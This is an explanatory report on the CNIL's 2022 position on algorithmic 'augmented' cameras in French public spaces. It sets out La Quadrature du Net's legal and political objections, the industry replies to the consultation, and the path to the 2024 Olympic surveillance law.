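# La Quadrature du Net and the CNIL's 2022 position on augmented cameras

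## What the CNIL proposed for augmented cameras in 2022

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), France's independent data protection authority, uses the term "augmented camera" for a video camera connected to software that analyses its images automatically, usually in real time. On 14 January 2022 the CNIL published a draft position on the use of such cameras in public spaces. ActuIA's *The CNIL launches a public consultation on the use of smart cameras* (2022) reported that anyone could comment until 11 March. The final position, published on 19 July, separated the uses that French law already allowed from those that would need a new law or decree.

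La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, was among those who replied to the CNIL's consultation. Since 2019 it and local groups have run Technopolice, a campaign against police surveillance technology. According to La Quadrature du Net (2023), the campaign soon concentrated on automated video analysis because towns were installing it so fast. The first examples in its reply, *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (2022), are Marseille, which wanted to detect "abnormal" behaviour, Suresnes, which let the company XXII train its algorithms on residents, and Roubaix, which had installed BriefCam software to follow people. The association calls such police uses "automated" (later "algorithmic") video surveillance. The CNIL's broader term, "augmented" cameras, also covers cameras in shops, billboards and metro stations.

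### What the software does

La Quadrature du Net's *What is “AI Video Surveillance”?* (2022) describes software that analyses footage from ordinary cameras, taking over work that control-room operators used to do by eye. The software processes the video as a series of still images. A model trained on example pictures marks the parts of each image that resemble a person, a bicycle or a suitcase. The program then matches those marks across images, and sometimes across cameras, to track where a person goes and when. It can also sort people by approximate age, gender or clothing. Finally, it applies preset rules, such as alerting an operator if a suitcase stays put while its owner walks away, or if the number of people in a square passes a threshold.

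Detecting posture is more complicated. According to interior ministry officials quoted in an April 2023 Assemblée nationale report, the software detects elbows, wrists and other joints as "key points" and draws lines between pairs of them to form the rough shape of a body. Distance, loose clothing, poor light and people blocking the view make this harder.

Police can set the final rule to flag a gathering, people who start running or someone who stays too long in one place. An advertiser can stop at the sorting stage, using estimates of a passer-by's age, gender and mood to choose what a billboard displays. A transport operator can count people, delete the images and tell passengers which trains have room. None of the three needs to know anyone's name, and much of the CNIL's reasoning depends on that.

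### The CNIL's earlier decisions

According to ActuIA's account of the July 2022 text, the CNIL was already arguing by 2018 that the rules for fixed and body-worn cameras, which dealt with people simply viewing images, did not extend to smart cameras.

In 2019 the CNIL objected to a plan by the Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region to test facial recognition at the gates of two lycées, one in Nice and one in Marseille. The region wanted to make entry safer and quicker. The CNIL replied that staff could do both with badges, which are far less intrusive, and that the trial was therefore neither necessary nor proportionate.

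The Valenciennes case came closer to the subject of the CNIL's 2022 position. Under a 2017 agreement, Huawei supplied the northern city with free cameras and three image-analysis programs, according to the Mediapart investigation relayed in *Valenciennes*, a thread on the Technopolice forum. Privacy International's *Huawei in Valenciennes* reports that there were 240 cameras, all capable of facial recognition, which the city had no right to use. The CNIL sent the city an unpublished warning on 12 May 2021 and confirmed it only in August, after Mediapart had disclosed it. The warning concerned number-plate reading and image analysis, and The Connexion's *French city warned over ‘intrusive’ use of CCTV to check number plates* quotes the CNIL on the system's "particularly intrusive character". The CNIL was therefore objecting to analytical software on town cameras a year before it published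 a general doctrine.

### Why the CNIL saw a change in nature

The CNIL's July 2022 doctrine starts from the claim that automated analysis is not a "simple technological evolution" of video devices but "a modification of their nature". Midy (2026) quotes this text for a parliamentary committee in *visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants grâce à l’usage d’outils numériques*.

The CNIL's argument is mostly about scale. In ordinary video surveillance, a few operators watch a few screens and nobody looks at most of the people filmed, whereas software examines everyone all the time. *CNIL draft recommendation on smart cameras*, a commentary on the January draft from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), adds that people may be subject to decisions made through a process they cannot see, and that a camera near a hospital or a place of worship could gather sensitive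 data on a large scale. Operators can also give the same equipment new tasks. The July text, as the Assemblée nationale quotes it, warns of a "generalised analysis of persons" whose extent depends on how far operators can adapt the system to potentially unlimited uses. The CNIL feared for people's freedom to move about, demonstrate and worship, and thought they might get used to this surveillance.

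*CNIL's position on "smart" cameras in public spaces*, an English summary of the final text, reports that the CNIL considered some installations riskier than others, depending on the place, the people exposed and the purpose. For example, advertising aimed at passers-by in an area popular with minors is riskier than an anonymous headcount.

In its *Position ACN sur la Consultation publique portant sur le Projet de Position* (2022), the Alliance pour la Confiance Numérique, the trade body for digital security firms, rejected the premise, arguing that analysis changes the use of video but not its nature. Jean-Michel Mis, then a deputy, had made a related point in a 2021 report to the prime minister, which the Assemblée nationale also quotes. He said the aim is to learn whether a set of public signals reveals a local danger, which need not involve prying into anyone's private life. Both points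 have some force, since the camera itself is unchanged and an alert about a crowd crush need not concern any individual. But the software has to process everybody in the frame to find the crush, and the CNIL objected to that processing. The disagreement also matters legally, because a town can argue that its existing camera permit covers the software if only the use of the video has changed, but the permit does not cover it if the nature of the video has changed.

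### Why facial recognition stayed outside

The CNIL excluded facial recognition because it had taken a position on it in 2019 and because a different legal regime applies to it. It also excluded places closed to the public (offices, storerooms), domestic use, sound detection, scientific research and the analysis of recordings after the event.

A CNIL infographic distinguishes biometric cameras from augmented ones. A biometric camera identifies or authenticates a unique person by comparing one template (a numerical description of a face, for instance) with another. An augmented camera categorises and analyses people without uniquely identifying them. EU law prohibits processing biometric data for unique identification, with narrow exceptions, and French police must meet a test of "absolute necessity" to process such data. The CNIL's *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?*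 treats facial recognition as a separate danger because a face is permanent, recognition could end anonymity in public, and error rates can vary with gender or skin colour.

Under this test, software that tracks someone across a town by the colour of their coat counts as augmented rather than biometric, so the stricter rules don't apply to it. La Quadrature du Net interprets "biometric" more broadly.

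### The tests for any camera

An operator must first work out which of two bodies of EU law governs its case. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers shops, transport companies and town halls when they are not policing. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 covers police and criminal justice authorities that process personal data to prevent, detect or prosecute offences. France transposed the directive into Title III of the 1978 Act, according to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale. These rules apply even if the operator deletes the images immediately, because anonymising data is itself a form of processing.

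The operator must then state an explicit and legitimate purpose. According to IAPP, the CNIL's draft would accept "managing the road" as a purpose, but not "classifying people in the street", because that describes the technique.

The operator must next show that the cameras are necessary, which means showing that nothing less intrusive would serve, such as an infrared counter or a guard, and that the software works. A trial at the Gare du Nord in October 2022 showed how hard it can be to meet the second requirement. According to the interior ministry's account to the Assemblée nationale, three of four products performed satisfactorily at detecting people who walked the wrong way or entered a forbidden zone. Of three products for detecting a person on the ground, two detected almost nothing, and the third caught 64% of cases on two cameras but raised dozens of false alarms. The better of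 two weapon detectors caught 28% of cases on two cameras. The ministry blamed hurried calibration and training images that did not resemble the station. That may be right, and the software may have improved since, but a buyer could hardly have called the weapon detector necessary on those figures.

Proportionality weighs a system's effects on people against what it achieves, given the data involved, the conditions of use and the safeguards. In 2025, the CNIL applied the same tests of necessity and proportionality to cameras that estimate customers' ages in tobacconists' shops. According to Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025), the CNIL found the cameras neither necessary nor proportionate, partly because customers had to submit to facial analysis just to buy something.

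Every operator also needs a legal basis, one of the grounds on which the GDPR permits processing. In the draft, the CNIL doubted that private operators could usually rely on their "legitimate interest", because people in a street do not expect software to analyse them. It could find no valid basis for advertising aimed at people by age, gender or emotion, and concluded that the practice would breach the GDPR. Operators must also post signs explaining what the software does, not merely that a camera is present, carry out an impact assessment, and take technical precautions such as lowering image resolution.

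### Why the right to object fails in a street

A camera that passes all these tests can still conflict with the right to object. Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to processing that rests on a public-interest task or on legitimate interest. The CNIL's *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables*, a legal annex of November 2024, stresses that people must be able to exercise this right in practice and explains why they usually cannot. The camera captures everyone who walks into view and cannot exclude those who have already objected. Some systems, such as security cameras, would also fail in their purpose if people could opt out.

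Suppliers proposed that people could object by making a particular gesture or wearing a distinctive sign. In its draft, the CNIL rejected both ideas as too burdensome. Its reasoning is persuasive, because people would have to mark themselves out in public to object, and the software would still need to analyse them to detect the gesture or sign.

Article 23 of the GDPR lets a state restrict the right to object for certain public aims if it adopts a text that justifies the restriction and sets safeguards. In July 2022 the CNIL concluded that most uses, even ones it thought legitimate, would be lawful only once public authorities had adopted such a text. ActuIA's examples include counting pedestrians, cars and cyclists to manage a road, matching transport capacity to crowds, and adjusting a building's energy use to the number of people inside. In the 2024 annex the CNIL relaxed this requirement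 slightly, accepting that a local authority may adopt the text itself, within its own powers, as long as the purpose is not policing.

### Why silence is not permission

France's Code of Internal Security authorises video surveillance of public places but contains no provision on algorithmic analysis. The deputies who reported to the Assemblée nationale in 2023 thought the code could therefore be read in two opposite ways, and said the legislature should fill the gap.

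In Midy's summary, the CNIL held that the Code's silence does not ban every use of automatic analysis, but that adding it to cameras governed by the Code requires a specific legal text. The claim that such analysis changes the nature of the cameras supports the second point. The Code's rules deal with cameras whose images people watch, so a permit under those rules covers only human viewing. Midy's summary is slightly too absolute, because the CNIL accepts statistical analysis on existing cameras that are validly authorised under the Code.

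The CNIL went further on policing. It held that French law did not authorise public authorities to detect or pursue offences with augmented cameras, whether a town used existing cameras or bought new ones. Article 34 of the Constitution reserves to Parliament the rules on the fundamental guarantees of public liberties, so a decree or a town council's vote is not enough. The CNIL gives the example of fly-tipping. Unless a law allows it, a town may not run software on its street cameras to catch people dumping rubbish, whether to intervene at once or to start proceedings later.

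According to ActuIA, the CNIL said that if the cameras proved effective at preventing thefts or attacks, a specific law should authorise them after a democratic debate and set out precise uses and guarantees. The CNIL is more reserved in the 2024 annex, where it writes that only a law "could possibly" settle whether such uses are legitimate. *CNIL’s position on “smart” cameras in public spaces* reports that the CNIL also recommended that the technology spread as little as possible. Still, by describing the law it would accept, the CNIL did some of the drafting, and La Quadrature du Net's dispute with it is largely about that.

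### The exception for statistics

Operators can use augmented cameras to produce anonymous statistics without any new legal text. EU and French law let them set aside the right to object for statistical work, for instance where objections would make the results unreliable or where people have no practical way to object. The CNIL requires that the output consist only of aggregated, anonymous figures and that the processing not serve an immediate operational decision, though the figures may inform later decisions.

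The CNIL's standard example is a metro operator that counts passengers and displays which trains are emptiest. The exception applies because the display informs travellers. If the operator used the count to adapt its service on the spot, the purpose would be operational and would require a legal text. The cameras and the counting could be identical in both cases, and passengers would lose no more privacy in the second. An inspector could not distinguish the two from the software alone and would have to check how the operator uses the numbers.

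Towns have used the exception. The CNIL inspected eight of them and, in *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo* (2024), accepted counts of pedestrians, bicycles and lorries but found that some towns had not told the public enough.

The table gives the CNIL's verdict on each use. Where a verdict comes from the draft or from a later document, the first column gives the date.

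| Use | CNIL's verdict | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time detection of offences or suspicious behaviour by public authorities | Unlawful without a specific law | Affects fundamental guarantees of public liberties, which Article 34 reserves to Parliament | ActuIA |
| Detection of fly-tipping by a town (2024) | Unlawful without a specific law | The town's aim is enforcement | CNIL |
| Counting road users to manage a road | Legitimate, but needs a law or decree | People cannot effectively object | ActuIA |
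| Matching transport capacity or a building's energy use to the number of people | Legitimate, but needs a law or decree | People cannot effectively object | ActuIA |
| Showing passengers the least crowded trains | Allowed | Anonymous statistics with no direct operational purpose | ActuIA |
| Measuring how many pedestrians, bicycles and lorries use an area (2024) | Allowed if the town informs the public | Statistical purpose | CNIL |
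| Advertising by age, gender or emotion (January 2022 draft) | Unlawful | No valid legal basis | IAPP |
| Estimating customers' ages in tobacconists' shops (2025) | Unlawful | Neither necessary nor proportionate | Lewis Silkin |
| Facial recognition | Outside the position | Separate rules for biometric data | CNIL |

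## La Quadrature du Net's answer of March 2022

Campaigners objected as soon as the CNIL opened its consultation. In *Caméras dites « intelligentes » ou « augmentées » dans les espaces publics*, a thread on the Technopolice forum, one participant wrote that the CNIL was helping to legalise these systems when it could have declared them illegal wherever towns used them, as it had in Valenciennes. Another doubted that the CNIL would listen to anyone but large organisations, and made the fair point that the draft's exception for statistics would remove the right to object in almost every case.

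One participant suggested that people send in well-explained answers, attack the consultation itself, or do both. La Quadrature du Net and its allies put a "counter-consultation" online, a form that collected people's arguments against the software and let them forward these to the CNIL. On 11 March 2022, the last day of the consultation, the association sent its own reply. In the first half, it argued that the software would make people less safe, and in the second, that existing law is enough to stop it.

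### The political case

La Quadrature du Net first argues that people who lack a private place to live or meet are filmed more, because they spend more time in streets and stations. It adds that software learns best from behaviour that appears often in its training footage, and that common street behaviour is easy to film. Suppliers also advertise software that detects loitering, begging and stationary groups, which are rarely offences. As evidence, the association cites a trial at Les Halles station, where RATP, the Paris transport operator, tested a system that picked out people who stayed still for more than 300 seconds.

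The point about exposure is clear enough without a study. The trial shows that an operator was interested in detecting people who stand still, but the association gives no figures on who set off the alerts. The training argument is plausible, although developers can film staged examples of rare events.

The association next claims that software distances police from the public, because officers no longer have to interpret what people are doing, and that police violence will grow as empathy declines. It cites Grégoire Chamayou's book on drone pilots and the story of police officers in Nancy whose empathy saved hundreds of people from a round-up during the Occupation. These are analogies, and control-room operators were already watching people through screens before the software was introduced. CNPEN (2023), the national digital ethics committee, wrote instead that the software augments the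 human operator's abilities.

The association has better evidence that machines replace staff, though its two examples don't show that police become more violent. The Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region had told the CNIL that facial recognition at its lycées was a response to a growing gap between security needs and available staff, after successive job cuts. The Nîmes metropolitan authority took almost €10 million from its water investment budget to buy software that detects anomalies.

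The third argument is about the labour that surveillance takes. France has about 250,000 police officers and gendarmes, who cannot follow everyone and so have to concentrate on serious crime. Following one political opponent across a city takes a team, and finding every placard critical of the government at a demonstration takes many hours of viewing. Software could do both with almost no labour. Courts, Parliament and the CNIL would gain no comparable capacity to check what the police did with it. The association offers no measurements, but the reasoning is strong and does not depend on the police having bad intentions. The national human rights commission (CNCDH) has a similar worry. Its *Surveillance de l'espace public* (2024) refers to the many official reports and legal articles that warn about the scale of the new video surveillance.

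The association also argues that the software would do little against violence, most of which happens away from the cameras. It says that sexual assaults almost always take place in private settings, citing an official figure that the victim knows the attacker in 91% of cases. But an acquaintance can also attack someone in the street, so this figure doesn't show where assaults happen. For homicides, the association relies on Paris-region statistics for 2007 to 2013 and leaves out conflicts between criminals, some of which presumably happen in public. The association is probably right that most violence happens away from the cameras, but its figures don't establish how much the cameras would miss.

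It also cites evaluations of ordinary cameras, including a 2020 report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, and a study commissioned by a gendarmerie research centre. The association says such evaluations unanimously find the cameras ineffective. Vendors of augmented cameras can reply that ordinary cameras fail because nobody watches most of the footage, which is the problem they claim to solve.

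A later case counts against the claim of no benefit at all. Interior ministry inspectors reported in 2024 that investigators could not identify a violent attacker on a scooter from poor footage, but had noticed his unusual two-coloured T-shirt. BriefCam's "appearance similarity" function searched hundreds of hours of seized video and found the shirt again almost ten days later. The inspectors considered the function indispensable to the arrest. This is a single success, chosen by the ministry's own inspectors, and it involved recorded footage, which the CNIL's position left out. La Quadrature du Net's *Note sur l'article 9 de la proposition de loi relative au renforcement*, a letter to deputies in November 2024, quotes the case at length to show that clothing can be enough to pick someone out.

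### What counts as biometric data

The legal half of the reply depends on the definition of biometric data in the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive. Data are biometric if they result from specific technical processing, relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. La Quadrature du Net argued that all algorithmic surveillance of people meets these conditions.

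La Quadrature du Net interprets "specific technical processing" as any program that isolates or characterises someone in a video. It interprets "characteristics" just as broadly, to include silhouette, height and hair colour, but also clothes, gestures, direction of travel and whether someone is sitting or standing.

The main dispute is over "unique identification". The association argues that software uniquely identifies people when it singles them out from those around them, even if nobody learns their names. It relies on *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. In paragraph 82, as the association quotes it, the Board concludes that an operator's purpose is unique identification if it wants to detect a person who comes back into a filmed area or enters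 another one, for instance to keep showing that person targeted advertising. The Board gives the example of a system that follows visitors to a shopping centre by their physical characteristics.

According to the association, police software singles people out in two ways. First, it recognizes them across images. To detect loitering, a program must match a person in one image to the same person in the next, so it gives each person a digital imprint made of their visible features. Second, it lets guards target them. Suppose the software detects a man of about thirty drawing on the wall of a metro carriage. Guards receive a description of his black hood and red shoes, find him and check his ticket. The association says that he has then been uniquely identified, regardless of how the software works internally.

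The recognition argument is better than the argument from targeted action. When a guard finds a man from a description, the guard identifies him, whereas the definition concerns what the processed data themselves allow. A human operator could also have radioed the same description.

In its 2024 letter, the association adds that the English versions of both EU texts use the phrase "single out". The phrase appears, however, in recitals about whether a person is identifiable at all, which is the test for personal data in general. If singling someone out were also enough for unique identification, much ordinary personal data about bodies and movements would become biometric, and EU lawmakers presumably wanted a narrower category.

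### Where the argument holds and where it weakens

The association's argument is strongest when software follows one person from camera to camera. The program creates an imprint from the first sighting, perhaps using build, height, skin colour and clothes, and compares it with imprints from other cameras. This closely resembles the Board's shopping centre example. It is also hard to reconcile with the CNIL's distinction, because an imprint matched between cameras looks very much like the template that makes a camera biometric.

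Tracking within a single camera's view is harder to classify. The Board wrote about people who return or move to another area, not about linking images taken a fraction of a second apart. If linking such images were enough to make software biometric, almost any software that analyses moving people would qualify. The association wants that result, but the passage it quotes does not go that far.

The association's argument is weakest on crowd density, because a program can estimate how full a platform is from one image, without following anybody. The association replies that software must recognise each person to avoid counting them twice, which is true of counting passers-by over an hour but not of measuring density at a given moment.

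How strongly the biometric argument applies to abandoned-bag detection depends on the product. Software that flags a suitcase with nobody near it does not need to recognise anyone. But the association's letter describes a European project in Paris and Marseille, Prevent PCP, in which the software detects that a bag has separated from a person and then retraces the owner's path through the station to see whether they come back. The biometric argument is much stronger for that design because the alert depends on following a person.

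Clothing raises a different difficulty, because it is not part of the body and calling it a behavioural characteristic stretches the term. The T-shirt led police to the scooter attacker, but the software would have matched anyone else wearing the same one, and ordinary police work then established who he was. The association's argument is stronger when the software combines clothing with build, height or gait.

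In its letter, the association cites in support the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, who in 2022 also treated sorting people by age or sex from bodily data as biometric. It also cites two legal scholars, Caroline Lequesne and Robin Médard Inghilterra. Lequesne groups facial, emotional and behavioural recognition together because they share techniques and security aims. That is a good reason to regulate them together, but it doesn't settle what the GDPR's definition of biometric data means. Médard Inghilterra argues more directly that BriefCam's filters for sex, bags, clothes and colours can single out one person, and therefore identify that person uniquely.

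The CNIL and industry can both rely on the EDPB's video surveillance guidelines. Eurosmart, a digital security industry association, notes in *EDPB Guidelines on "video surveillance"* that Article 9 of the GDPR, which protects sensitive data, does not apply when an operator only wants to distinguish categories of people. That supports the CNIL's separation of analysis from identification and refutes La Quadrature du Net's claim that every use is biometric. This reasoning does not help much with systems that follow people across cameras.

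The CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024), a formal notice ordering the interior ministry to comply with the law, found that the ministry had breached the rule on sensitive data. The breach consisted of one use of facial recognition in summer 2023 and the failure to block the function. The CNIL mentioned "appearance similarity" and wrote that functions resembling biometric processing were still available in the ministry's software, but it did not take the opportunity to say whether appearance similarity was itself biometric.

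The EU AI Act of 2024 partly supports the association's position. Its definition of biometric data, in Article 3(34), still requires technical processing and bodily or behavioural characteristics, but omits the requirement of unique identification that was in the European Commission's 2021 proposal. Data about someone's gait could therefore be biometric even if a system only sorts people into groups. But the definition is for the purposes of the AI Act, and under recital 14 courts should interpret it in the light of the GDPR's definition. The Act defines biometric identification separately, as comparison with data stored in a database. It left the Law Enforcement Directive's definition unchanged, and the association bases its case against police use on that directive.

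### What would follow from the biometric label

If the association is right about the definition, operators need an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data. The association finds none for shops and advertisers. Nobody can collect valid consent from everyone who crosses a square, and the Board has written that people do not make sensitive data public merely by walking past a camera. Even with an exception, an advertiser would have to show that analysing passers-by is necessary, and companies have advertised for decades without it.

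French police face a stricter rule under Article 88 of the 1978 data protection act, which requires absolute necessity, appropriate safeguards and one of three grounds: authorisation by law or regulation, protection of someone's vital interests, or data that the person has manifestly made public. La Quadrature du Net rejects the grounds of vital interests and public data, but doesn't address authorisation by law or regulation. This is a serious gap, because the CNIL had a new law in mind. Parliament could therefore still have legislated under the biometric label, but it would have had to meet the test of absolute necessity, which the association thinks no such system could pass.

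The association wrote in 2022 that processing is necessary only if no other means can achieve the aim. In January 2023 the EU Court of Justice, ruling on police collection of biometric and genetic data in case C-205/21, required a particularly rigorous assessment of necessity, which is met if less intrusive means could not reasonably achieve the aim as effectively. The Court's test is easier for police to meet than the association's, because they can argue that guards are slower or miss more.

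The association cites several decisions to show that existing tests work. They include the CNIL's objection to facial recognition at the two lycées and its warning to Valenciennes, in which it told the city to justify each category of data and each software function, and to document that nothing less intrusive would be enough. The association also cites a 2018 ruling in which the administrative appeal court in Nantes rejected a town's camera network because crime figures did not justify cameras near schools, shops and bars. It quotes a December 2020 ruling on police drones by the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, but the quoted passage is about whether the case was urgent.

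Most of these decisions applied the ordinary necessity test, and the Nantes case involved no biometric data. That helps the association more than it seems to have noticed, because existing law can stop a system even if the biometric argument fails. Lewis Silkin describes another example, the CNIL's 2025 rejection of age-estimating cameras in tobacconists' shops, which required no new statute.

### Standing still for 300 seconds

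The Les Halles trial shows why the definition matters. Suppose a system alerts staff whenever someone has stood still in a station hall for 300 seconds. At five images a second, the software has to determine that 1,500 images show the same person.

La Quadrature du Net argues that the system processes biometric data because it isolates a person, records a behaviour (standing still), recognises that person from image to image, marks them on a monitor and directs a guard to them. The association considers this unlawful whether the purpose is policing or something else. For policing, the operator must show absolute necessity, and cannot do so because a guard walking through the hall could see the same thing. For commercial purposes or managing passenger flow, the operator needs consent or another exception, and will have neither. A developer could try to avoid this objection by having the program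 check only whether a human shape occupies the same spot, regardless of whether it is the same person. The argument about recognition would then fail, although the system would still direct a guard to someone.

The CNIL would begin with the system's purpose. The system does not compare templates to identify people, so it is an augmented camera. If police or transport security staff use it to find suspicious behaviour, they need a specific law. If the operator uses it to clear a congested passage, people cannot effectively exercise their right to object, so a law or regulation must set that right aside. If it produces only anonymous figures on waiting times, perhaps to redesign the hall, the operator may use it without a new law or regulation.

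In March 2022, the CNIL and the association both read the law as prohibiting the alert to a guard. They differed on what could make it lawful, since under the CNIL's reading Parliament could authorise it without having to show absolute necessity. The association would also prohibit the statistics, which the CNIL would allow. In its *Observations relatives à la consultation publique de la CNIL sur les caméras* (2022), dated the day before the association's reply, RATP asked the CNIL to relax its position. Parliament has not authorised everything the Les Halles system did. CNIL's *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024) lists the eight events that software may detect under the 2023 Olympic law, and standing still is not among them.

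### Necessity or risk

In its draft, the CNIL imagined a law whose conditions would vary with the purpose, circumstances and risks. It argued that the real need for these cameras had to be assessed above the level of individual towns, which were installing them without a coherent approach. La Quadrature du Net answered that the CNIL and the courts could already do this with the general tests in existing law.

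The association's main objection to grading systems by risk concerns the burden of proof. Under absolute necessity, the police must show in each case that they cannot achieve their aim without the system, and the people filmed do not have to prove that it harms them. If lawmakers grade systems by risk, the association argues, the interests of the police and the public start with equal weight and someone has to balance them. The public will usually lose, because the harm of mass surveillance is spread across many people and hard to demonstrate, while the police can point to a recent crime in the news. A system might also be approved because it is less dangerous than another, even though neither is necessary. As an example, the association imagines a legislator who bans facial recognition of everyone in a street but allows it for some of them.

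This is a good argument about evidence, but the association exaggerates what the CNIL proposed. The CNIL still requires operators to demonstrate necessity before they install anything. The association also cites a 2014 statement by the former working party of EU data protection authorities as a formal rejection of the risk-based approach. In the passages quoted, the working party says that people's rights and the basic principles must not vary with risk, but it does not exclude heavier duties for riskier processing. French law already requires an impact assessment only where the risk is high.

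The burden could still shift in another way. Once Parliament has decided that a class of uses is justified, a police force can cite the statute, and anyone who objects may have to challenge the statute itself. The CNIL holds that an elected parliament should choose which surveillance the country accepts, and that the police may not use the software until it does. In the association's view, Parliament would be reopening a question that the law had already answered. Unease about a new law extended beyond campaigners. *Caméras intelligentes* (2022), a contribution from the think tank Renaissance Numérique, has a subtitle pleading against opening a new breach in the rule of law.

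### Whether safeguards work

The CNIL expected a law to come with safeguards. Drawing on about ten years of litigation, La Quadrature du Net replied that impact assessments, CNIL inspections, local oversight and public information had not stopped authorities from breaking the law. By the time it won a case, the authorities had usually already been using the system, sometimes on a large scale. It won by showing that a system did not meet a legal requirement, above all necessity.

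Later evidence supports much of this. The CNIL found that the national police had used BriefCam products since 2015 but had sent the required declaration of compliance only in December 2023 and the impact assessment in January 2024. These safeguards had been formally in place for years, but the police sent both documents after the news site Disclose revealed the software's use. Disclose's investigation also prompted the CNIL's inspection.

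But the same episode is also a problem for the ban the association proposes. Police used facial recognition in 2023 although the law already prohibited it and an internal instruction had repeated the ban that February. Like an impact assessment, a strict rule still has to be enforced, and the association admits that it and the CNIL often fail to discover and challenge systems in time. It answers that a ban at least gives courts a simple rule to apply, whereas a list of permitted uses would encourage suppliers to install everything quickly.

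La Quadrature du Net found support in a June 2021 joint opinion on the proposed AI Act, in which the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that wide exceptions can make a ban meaningless. The two bodies asked for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in public spaces, including faces, gait and other behavioural signals. But their request for a new ban suggests that they did not think existing law clearly prohibited every such use. By 2023 the association was also asking for a new ban, and its dossier for members of parliament on the Olympic bill has a section on the need for one.

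## From the July 2022 position to the Olympic law of 2023

The association's reply was one of more than 450 that the CNIL received during the consultation. About 240 came directly from citizens, the association gathered another 175, and professionals sent 31. The association later cited the number of replies as a sign of public concern in its dossier for members of parliament, *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023). The subject did interest people outside the trade, but consultation replies don't measure public opinion as a poll would, and the association's campaign against the software collected more than a third of them.

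### What contributors asked for

In February 2023 La Quadrature du Net published replies that companies, public bodies and others had sent to the CNIL. One came from AN2V (2022), the national association for "video protection". It had 155 members at the end of 2021, including almost every maker of image-analysis software.

AN2V complained mainly about uncertainty. Some of its members' clients refused to install analytical software for fear of a sanction, while others bought and used it. The departmental commissions that examine camera projects gave different answers to the same request. AN2V thought the draft treated anything the law did not authorise as forbidden. It asked for a quick amendment to the Code of Internal Security to allow some analysis and the training of software, and eventually for a single statute on all cameras. It also wanted a supervised right to run large trials in places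 open to the public. It warned that French suppliers might disappear and leave the market to foreign ones if companies had to wait for a law or decree.

AN2V also wanted the CNIL's position to cover less software. Under its proposal, software that detects neither people nor vehicles, such as programs that spot smoke or measure river levels, would need no authorisation. Software that counts people or detects intruders, weapons or someone running would need authorisation but only light supervision, because AN2V thought these uses involved no personal data. The CNIL's position would apply only to software that records details about a person, such as their sex, age, gait or the colour of their clothes.

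The exemption for smoke and rivers is sensible. The claim about weapons and running is harder to defend, because software cannot detect someone drawing a gun without processing that person's image. AN2V had a better argument about the right to object. The GDPR lets an operator with compelling legitimate grounds refuse an objection, and AN2V thought security would qualify. But the operator must show that those grounds outweigh the objector's interests, which is difficult for everyone in a street at once.

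Other trade bodies were more supportive of the draft. PERIFEM, the retail federation, backed the CNIL's initiative in its *Réponse à consultation* (2022) and called it a first step towards greater legal certainty. ACN (2022), the digital security trade body, also welcomed the approach, but like AN2V it denied that analysis changes the nature of video.

In comments dated 18 March, a week after the deadline, the national digital ethics committee (CNPEN, 2022) asked the CNIL to avoid "intelligent" and "augmented" because such words make technical devices sound human. Another contributor, 810 (2023), was concerned about templates, which can connect a person's actions over time before anyone identifies them. It wanted the CNIL to define a "red line" and thought that only a human should be able to link a template to an actual person, leaving a record each time. The think tank Renaissance Numérique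 came closest to La Quadrature du Net, arguing that the existing framework let the CNIL control deployment.

### What changed in July

The final text met few of these demands. The CNIL kept the word "augmented" and the claim that analysis changes the nature of video. It also kept the exception for statistics but did not extend it, as AN2V wanted, to measuring crowding in real time so that an operator could act on it. La Quadrature du Net did not get the answer it wanted either, since the CNIL still considered that a new law could make police uses lawful.

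The CNIL responded to fears that the cameras would spread by saying that public authorities should limit them to the most legitimate cases, to avoid "a disproportionate multiplication of these devices" (quoted in ActuIA). It acknowledged the concern but left the decision to the authorities that wanted the cameras.

The contribution from Ville et Eurométropole de Strasbourg (2023), written by the city's data protection office, reproduces a heading from the January draft on the need for a legal text "authorising and governing most types of device". The final version changed "most" to "certain". According to *CNIL’s position on “smart” cameras in public spaces*, most deployments still needed a law or regulation under the final text, so the change does not show that the CNIL had decided to let many more devices operate without a new law. ActuIA was already describing possible texts to govern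 "certain uses" when the consultation opened. The new heading may have been more accurate, since statistical uses needed no new text, and it sounded less like a request to authorise almost everything.

### The Olympic bill

The interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, appeared before a Senate committee on 25 October 2022 to discuss security at the Games. According to La Quadrature du Net, he conceded that towns' automated systems were illegal but did not call on the towns to stop using them.

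The government then included algorithmic analysis in its bill for the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. Article 7 would let software analyse images from street cameras and drones to report predetermined events in real time. Vie publique's *Sécurité des JO 2024 de Paris* (2023) lists the bill's other provisions, including genetic tests for doping and changes to align the Code of Internal Security with the GDPR.

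In its December 2022 opinion, the CNIL found that the bill's safeguards followed its July recommendations. The bill provided for a trial limited in time and place, with specific purposes linked to serious risks. The software would not process biometric data, connect to other files or make decisions automatically. But the CNIL called even an experimental deployment "a turning point" and regretted having to give its opinion in a hurry.

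La Quadrature du Net sent its dossier to members of parliament in January 2023, asking them to delete Article 7. The group repeated the biometric argument and said that the bill could not escape EU law simply by declaring that the software processed no biometric data. This is legally correct, because a national statute cannot change an EU definition, but whether the software meets that definition is a separate question.

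In the dossier, the association also argued that several of the bill's safeguards were technically impossible. The bill required training data to be relevant and representative, but the association replied that machine learning starts from huge quantities of data and only later establishes which features matter. This is an overstatement, since a developer can still choose footage with different stations, lighting and crowds.

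The association made a similar objection to the requirement to log how the software operated, because engineers often cannot tell how a deep neural network reached a result. An inspector could still use a log to count false alarms, even if it could not explain them. The dossier's argument about reuse is more persuasive. A supplier that has to delete its training images keeps the model trained on them and can adapt it to other purposes. For example, the association says a program that detects someone standing still in the road could later be used to find people begging on the pavement.

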